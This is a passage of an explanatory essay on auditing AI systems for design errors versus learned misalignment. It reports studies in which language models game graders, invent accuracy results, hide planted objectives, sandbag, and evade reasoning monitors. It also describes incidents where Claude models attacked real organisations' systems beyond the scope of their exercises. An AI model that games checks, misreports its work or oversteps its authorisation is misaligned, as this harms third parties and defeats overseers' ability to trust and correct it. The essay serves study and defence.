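If a system behaves differently without an assumption, the assumption matters, but it isn't necessarily wrong. For example, removing a self-driving car's penalty for collisions would greatly change how it drives, but that wouldn't make the penalty a mistake.

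A test that changes nothing can also mislead. Under the lender's original four rules, an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.45 and a credit score of 600 has two grounds for refusal. If an auditor removes one refusal rule at a time, the applicant is still refused, and the auditor might conclude that neither rule mattered. Testing pairs would help, but 20 assumptions make 190 pairs, and each test may require training a new agent. Removing assumptions also can't reveal a variable the designer left out, which somebody has to think of adding.

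### Designing the system twice

Another way to find errors is to have several people design the same structure independently and compare the results. If the designs disagree, at least one is wrong or the instructions are ambiguous. Agreement is harder to interpret. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when different methods produce similar reward models, those models are more likely to be correct, which is reasonable if the methods tend to make different mistakes.

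Knight and Leveson tested that assumption for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence decision. The researchers ran every program on a million inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time.

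But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 130 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

Most failures still involved only one program, so comparing the programs would have exposed many faults. But the result means that agreement between designers is weaker evidence than a simple calculation suggests, and the method at least doubles the design work. Language models can produce extra designs with little effort, but several designs from one model may share even more mistakes than designs by students who took the same courses.

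All 27 students worked from the same specification as the reference program. If it had asked for the wrong decision, every program could have agreed on a wrong answer. The other methods share this weakness, because each can only compare the structure with something else. An auditor needs the lender's policy, or someone who knows it, to find the lender's mistyped limit. To discover that a driving reward ignores pedestrians, the auditor needs a person, a law or an accident record to show that hitting one is bad.

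## How are learned errors found, and how can the two be told apart?

An auditor can't find a learned error by reading the system's design or code. CoinRun's reward, actions and network would look the same whether training had produced an agent that fetches the coin or one that runs to the right. To find the error, the auditor has to test the trained system in new situations, examine its internals, or, if it is a language model, read the reasoning it writes before it acts.

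Asking the model takes less work but is unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with a defined scope. It counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope or breaks an explicit rule. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in one round of tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

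### Tests outside the training conditions

Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's error because the researchers knew which coincidence to break, but an auditor usually has to guess. If a model misbehaves in one situation out of a thousand, 1,000 random tests still have a 37% chance of missing it. For example, an auditor who never asked for answers in Python format would have cleared the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code.

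Making the task harder is one way to search for learned errors without knowing what triggers them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on practical jobs, such as searching logs or training a small classifier, that could be done honestly or by a shortcut. Two Claude models never took a shortcut on the standard jobs, but they cheated 1.8% and 1.2% of the time on harder versions, which had the same shortcuts but took about twice as many steps to do honestly. Either increase alone could be chance, but the rate rose for all 13 models.

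The auditor also has to recognise cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detectors on programming tasks: hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and a second language model as judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether people could find a model's wrong goal without being told what it was. To plant the goal, they first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in the learned graders that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model went on to exploit others that it had only seen described in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general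 goal of getting high scores from the graders. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this goal.

Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three succeeded, the fastest in about 90 minutes. They searched the data, probed the model's behaviour and used *sparse autoencoders*, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can often name. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. The comparison probably overstates the value of inspecting weights, because the training data included the invented documents, and a team that found those had most of the answer.

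A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The four versions differed in how the model had learned the behaviour and how it had learned not to admit to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

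With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the chat format. These continuations may reveal things the target has learned to hide in conversation.

Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity helped less, and sometimes did harm:

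- **A clue that worked.** One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Chat alone found this in 1 of 16 runs on one version. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to regulation and raised the count to 8, although two of the tools that only send text reached 15.
- **A clue that went to waste.** For models that cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder displayed features about the format of competitive programming problems. The auditor asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.
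- **False confessions.** Pushing the internal activity towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have. The auditor followed these up, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which type is closer to a model that picks up a wrong goal by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes only a small and fairly readable part of the network.

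Attempts to plant a behaviour in a model can also fail, which complicates the scoring. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before testing a new auditing method on them. Only seven passed, by showing their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model did. The method worked on all seven in the researchers' setup, but this is weak evidence that it would find behaviours that rarely appear.

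Auditors have more trouble with a model that hides an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried prompting the models, inspecting their internals and training them further, but could not reliably identify the underperformers.

### Reading the model's reasoning

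Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it can sometimes find a learned error directly. In one of Thaman's tasks, a model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. The model read the program that would check its work, noticed that the program never opened the classifier, and submitted an empty file in its place with invented accuracy figures. In its reasoning, the model described this as prioritising a valid submission under time pressure.

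Among the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit rationale. A monitor that relied on stated reasons would have missed the other 28%. OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring as one of several safeguards and has warned that it may stop working. In May 2026, AISI published a report on how well current ways of overseeing AI systems would keep working as the systems become more capable, and what could weaken them.

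### Policies that people can read

A designer can make some learned errors easier to find by requiring a readable policy. Suppose the CoinRun agent had to be a short program. "Move right and avoid enemies" and "move towards the coin and avoid enemies" would have earned the same reward in training, but a reader could tell which one the search had found. Verma and colleagues' racing programs are readable in this way.

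Readable programs can perform worse than neural networks. Verma and colleagues trained a neural network to drive, then searched for a program that imitated it. The programs had slower lap times than the network, but they drove more smoothly and did better on unfamiliar tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues later re-examined four studies that had credited programs with this kind of robustness, and found that neural networks could do as well after simple changes, such as using only the few inputs that the programs used or training on a reward that favoured caution. So some of the benefit came from other hand-built choices made alongside the programs.

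In small games, converting a neural network into a form that can be verified may not reduce its performance. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, converted neural networks into decision trees that performed equally well, and proved that one of them never loses a toy version of Pong. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model.

People are also worse at predicting behaviour from a readable description than designers tend to assume. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of formal rules for an agent in a capture-the-flag game and asked whether the rules would keep the agent safe and let it finish its task. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the rules, so they did worst on the faulty ones, which an audit is meant to catch. A short program is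 therefore most useful when a computer can check it as well.

### Changing the learner or changing the structure

Finding bad behaviour isn't enough to tell where it came from. After surveying 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that researchers can't identify the kind of failure behind a symptom such as evaluation gaming without evidence of the mechanism. Researchers can get such evidence by changing either the learner or the structure while keeping the other fixed.

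Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a large example of changing the learner. The company, which tests AI systems for safety, put 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and counted how often each one cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using. Across all the scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for a model that scored 4.1%), but not nearly wide enough to explain that difference.

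The scenarios were the same for every model, so they can't explain the difference. But the cause may still be a designer's error in training. The models differ in size, data and the rewards their developers used, and a faulty grader at one company could have trained its model to cheat.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but developers then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. On Thaman's tasks, V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. Thaman calls this strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning goes with more cheating, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

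Thaman also kept the models the same and changed the structure. The standard version of the benchmark followed common practice by storing the grading scripts and some of the answers where an agent could read them. The hardened version restricted access to files, checked each step and protected the grader. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% across all models and tasks, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had copied the answers from a file it was not supposed to use. After Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task without cheating.

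Instructions are also part of the structure. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under it. Some of the remaining cheating also changed form, with models searching the web less and probing the test's infrastructure more.

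Both designs assume that the learner stays the same during the test, but agents in a group may change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. When these agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record. The model's weights did not change, so an auditor who tested one fresh copy would have underestimated the problem.

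### Why the blame does not divide into shares

Such experiments cannot show what share of the cheating was the designer's fault, because cheating needs both a loophole and a model that exploits it, and removing either one removes most of the cheating. In Thaman's figures, replacing R1-Zero with V3 lowers the cheating rate by 13.3 percentage points, from 13.9% to 0.6%. If hardening worked as well on R1-Zero as it did on average, it would remove 87.7% of the cheating, or 12.2 points. The two reductions add up to 25.5 points, almost twice the original rate.

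The experiments can show which changes would have prevented the failure. They can also approximate the perfect-learner test. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate of the 13 models on Thaman's standard tasks, 88.5%, and never cheated. The structure therefore allowed the intended behaviour, and the models that cheated had a legitimate way to complete most of the tasks. The loophole was still a fault in the structure, because a perfect learner that cared only about passing the checks could have used it.

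### A misconfigured test and models that ignored the signs

Four incidents at Anthropic involved both kinds of error. Claude models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target in hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. Instead, they attacked real organisations' systems.

The designers were clearly responsible for part of the failure. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did have it, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes to a misconfiguration inside the partner's test environment. The instructions also did not state which systems were in scope. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

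Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), concluding that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued their task recklessly. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

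The investigators changed the evidence while keeping the model the same. They reran models from points in the original transcripts with edited information:

- **Claude Mythos 5** mostly carried on when they made it clearer that the systems were real, even though it acknowledged more often that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise it as real.
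- **Claude Opus 4.7** had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise included it. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- **An internal research model** had stopped once it realised that its target was real. In most reruns it continued, so the original outcome may have been luck.

They also changed the model while keeping the situation the same. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to predict what they would do on the real internet.

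The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, and the model still took unauthorised actions. This suggests that the misconfiguration was not necessary for this kind of behaviour.

The source of the learned share remains unknown. Anthropic found biased reasoning in reinforcement learning transcripts, but this reasoning did not become more common during training, so the rewards probably did not favour it directly. The usual audits had also missed the problem. Pre-release tests had never combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution. One type of monitor, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from that reasoning that the systems were simulated. These findings are Anthropic's account of its own models. METR, an independent evaluation group, is investigating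 the same incidents.

### The two errors compared

The two errors differ in practice mostly because their fixes have different scopes. Isolating the test environment would protect outsiders from every model that runs in it, but a model that behaves the same way could still do harm elsewhere. Retraining the model would help wherever it runs, but the next model placed in the faulty environment might fail in a different way.

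| | Designer misspecification | Learned misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| What can an auditor inspect? | The reward, state description, rules, tests and instructions | The trained system's behaviour, internal activity and written reasoning |
| When can someone find it? | Before training, if there is a statement of the intended objective to compare with the design | Once training has produced the error, and often only in situations that training left out |
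| Does more data help? | Not if the structure is hard, and a better learner may exploit the error more | Yes, if the data cover the situations where the system goes wrong; more of the same data may not help |
| Does it repeat across copies? | Yes, and it also affects new systems trained within the same structure | Yes in copies of the same trained model, but a new training run may learn something else |
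| Who can fix it? | Whoever controls the structure, often with a small edit | Whoever can retrain the model; others can only restrict or replace it |

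## How much structure should a designer build in?

The best-known argument for building in very little is about capability. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods, which improve as computing gets cheaper, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. A similar shift came in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton concedes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but argues that progress eventually levels off and the added complexity makes it harder to use more computing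 power.

In all these cases success was easy to score, by whether a chess program won or a transcript matched the spoken words. People still wrote the rules of chess and the definition of a win by hand, and no amount of search would have corrected a mistake in them. The lesson is about how to reach a goal, but alignment also requires the right goal. With the wrong one, more computing power can make the outcome worse. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, for example, larger networks exploited flaws in the reward that smaller ones did not.

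Part of the argument carries over. Many of the errors described so far came from building a designer's theory of how to do the task into the reward, as with the penalty for changing lanes and the bonus for riding towards the goal. A designer who followed Sutton's advice would reward the result and leave out the theory, or include it only as a starting guess that experience can correct, as potential-based shaping does. Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, which is a reason to doubt any hand-written list of what people value. But a system that learns values from data has no final result, like a win at chess, to show whether it learned the right ones.

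### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, take nearly the opposite position. They argue that a safety-critical AI system needs a quantitative guarantee, which it would get from three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
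- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system can remain a black box. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of rules, and the world model might be a set of traffic scenarios with models of other road users. Monitors would check during each trip whether the world model's assumptions still held. If any failed, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of core safety rules.

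Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also compare AI with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This comparison makes their proposal look a little stronger than it is, because people rarely disagree about what a bridge should do.

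The main objection is that a proof covers only what the world model and specification describe, so whoever writes them has to get them right. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. Engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, but specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would be much harder. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm might work in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

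Their answers vary in strength. One is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, this is about 90% if ε is 0.0001, but only about 37% if ε is 0.001. The guarantee can therefore weaken over long periods, and someone still has to estimate ε.

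Another answer is that an AI system would need an accurate model of the world to reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, so accurate models must be possible. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that people could write such a model, understand it, or get an honest copy from the AI.

Their most convincing answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world and some statement of what the system should do. A written world model and specification make these explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. Colorado's incorrect benefit rules, for instance, were easier to challenge once people could compare them with the law.

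Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help. Language models could write parts of the world model, and neural networks could define concepts that are hard to express formally. This would reduce the work, but it could also bring learned errors into the structure meant to guard against them. For example, a proof that a car will never hit a pedestrian doesn't cover a woman pushing a bicycle if the neural network that defines "pedestrian" fails to classify her as one.

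### The British programme in 2026

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

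Both parts of the plan have changed. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models had improved faster than David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had expected, and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. His successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the £18 million for that work had gone to tools for formal modelling and verification. She also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme is now starting with cybersecurity and will end in late 2027.

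Ammann agrees with the critics that the burden falls on the specification, and says that as AI does more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases, and research on how the people affected can help decide which risks are acceptable.

Starting with cybersecurity makes sense given the objection, because "nobody can log in without the right credentials" is much easier to specify than "this advice is harmless". There is also a precedent in an earlier American military programme, where verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. ARIA hopes to move on to areas such as power grids and medical devices, where the world model would have to cover much more than software.

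### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer can also build a system that allows for the designer's own mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat the reward function it receives as evidence about the one its designer intended. That evidence applies only to the kinds of situations the designer had in mind.

In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She designs the reward for maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise. If it optimises the reward exactly as written, it may drive straight through the lava.

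Inverse reward design assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she wants on the training maps. The robot can then calculate how likely each possible intended reward is:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote for each kind of terrain, and w is a set she might have intended. φ̃ is the average amount of each terrain the robot crosses on the training maps when it follows w̃, so w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if Alice intended w. β represents how good she is at designing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward she could have written.

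Suppose the designer could have written only two rewards, one that leads the robot along a dirt path and one that leads it across the grass. If she dislikes grass, the dirt path is worth 1 to her and the grass route 0. If she cares only about speed, these values are reversed. With β = 2, the probability that she writes the dirt-path reward is e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, if she dislikes grass, and 12% if she cares only about speed. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to the two preferences, it will assign 88% probability to her disliking grass after it sees the dirt-path reward.

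Now suppose the intended weight for lava could be −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. The robot has learned something about grass from Alice's choice, but all three lava weights explain that choice equally well because none of the training routes crosses lava.

A robot that is uncertain about the weight for lava still has to choose a route. Say a direct route across one square of lava is worth 8 plus the weight for lava, and a detour is worth 5. The average weight for lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible weights. Here the worst plausible weight for lava is −10, which makes the direct route worth −2, so the robot takes the detour.

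In the simulations, lava covered about 5% of each test map. A robot using this method reliably avoided the lava when it could tell the types of terrain apart. The method also worked when two sensors that had agreed in training gave conflicting readings, because the robot chose a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder test, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and had no category for lava. The method did nearly as well when the reward used these measurements directly. Both this method and the literal robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, so some lava could look like a target.

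This approach makes the robot too cautious. If Alice had forgotten to mention a pot of gold, the robot would avoid it for the same reason it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer about unfamiliar things. A method by He and Dragan develops this idea by searching for situations to show the designer.

### What the robot assumes about its designer

Inverse reward design still depends on hand-built structure, because someone has to choose the possible rewards, the value of β and the situations the designer supposedly had in mind. The experiments considered only rewards that are weighted sums of measured features. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wanted.

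Planning for the worst case also requires a baseline for comparing the possible rewards. A very uncertain robot will tend to stay where it is if its starting position counts as zero under all of them, or to repeat its typical training behaviour if that counts as zero instead. The second baseline worked best in the researchers' preliminary tests, but they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

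The method also assumes that the designer's reward works reasonably well in training, which isn't always true. In the food-and-water study, one expert wrote a reward that an agent could maximize by drinking forever. A robot using inverse reward design could take that reward as evidence that the expert wanted it to stay at the water. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model of errors was simple and planned to study systematic mistakes.

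Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examined how much a wrong model of a person affects the reward a robot infers from demonstrations. Their work is closely related to inverse reward design, because one approximate form of that method treats the written reward as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

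Their first result is discouraging because it shows that a robot can get a person's reward badly wrong even when its model of that person's behaviour is almost exactly right. For any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, such as steering, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. However, the proof depends on an artificial person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot observed, and real people are unlikely to behave like that.

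The second result is more encouraging. If behaviour depends on the reward in a sufficiently regular way, then

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person.

The error in the model is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and c is a positive constant that is larger when behaviour is more regular, so halving the error halves the limit. The condition roughly means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will never lead them to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that a simple navigation task breaks this condition but that many natural human biases satisfy it. In their experiments, which included real people's demonstrations in a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

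This limits the error in the reward's parameters, but not the harm a robot might do. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments can turn a small error in the reward into a large loss. They also assume that the data identify a single reward, but Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data are consistent with several rewards.

### From rules to explained principles

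AI companies face a similar choice when they write down how their language models should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. It replaced a list of standalone principles with a document that mostly explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic argues that a model needs to understand these reasons to act well in new situations, and that rules can work badly when a situation is unexpected or the model follows them too rigidly. In the constitution, Anthropic compares this approach to trusting senior professionals to use their judgement instead of a checklist.

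Anthropic acknowledges that rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable. It keeps some "hard constraints", such as never giving significant help with a bioweapons attack. It also wants Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight, even above ethics, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This priority is meant to limit the harm from learned misalignment, but Claude must also learn it through the same training, which could fail to instil it.

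In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company was reorganising its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Like Anthropic, OpenAI reasons that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update drops much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI keeps firm safety boundaries and a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions.

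Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the change is smaller than it looks. He found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines. In his view, OpenAI still relies on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. This is a serious problem for guidance based on principles, because people and models need hard examples to learn how to apply principles that conflict.

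According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes how detailed and open Anthropic's document is, including about generally putting Anthropic's interests before those of users, but thinks the transparency could have been more meaningful.

Replacing detailed rules with the model's judgement moves risk from the designer back to the learner. The designer has fewer chances to write a bad rule, but more depends on what the model learns. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect its new guidance and that it is exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026). Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

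Errors may also be harder to identify. Testers can check whether a model helps with a bioweapons attack, but they may disagree about whether an answer shows enough care. The perfect-learner test is less useful in such cases because it needs a clear statement of what the designer intended.

One of OpenAI's changes, quoted by Mowshowitz, instead adds a rule to treat the side effects of actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. Claude models had treated real side effects as simulated when they attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. The rule might not have prevented those attacks, though, because the models' instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access.

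### Conditions that favour structure or learning

Hand-built structure is a better choice when the domain is stable. The laws of motion behind ACAS X will not change. Drug codes do change, and Brigham and Women's Hospital lost thousands of alerts after changing one. A learned system can also become outdated, but it can learn from new data if people keep collecting them. Hand-written rules have an advantage when a change is announced in advance. If a government changes a tax rate, a programmer can update a rule before the new rate takes effect, while a system that learns from past tax returns would have no examples yet.

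The case for structure is also stronger when failures are rare and severe, because a learner sees few or none of them. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a car drives a million miles without needing intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But being 95% confident of that would take about three million miles without a failure, and the result would apply only while the car and its surroundings stayed the same.

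Designers overlook rare dangers too, as Alice did with lava and Uber did with pedestrians outside crosswalks. Some restrictions can help even against dangers nobody has listed. For example, disconnecting a test environment from the internet protects outside systems from attacks that its designers never imagined.

A designer with plenty of data has more reason to rely on learning, or on soft structure that matters less as data accumulate. With little data, a coarse description of the state may work better, as François-Lavet and colleagues found. The data also have to cover the right situations, which CoinRun's training levels did not.

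If people can easily notice and reverse a system's mistakes, they can let it learn by making them. A FlashFill user who sees "Los" instead of "Los Angeles" can correct it and give the program another example. Nobody can undo the harm when a self-driving car hits someone, so a hard limit on the car's behavior may be worth some lost performance.

The structure itself also has to be reversible. The Tartu researchers could replace their steering grid as soon as they saw it was causing trouble. Robodebt's averaging rule was easy to remove from the software, but the people it harmed could not change it.
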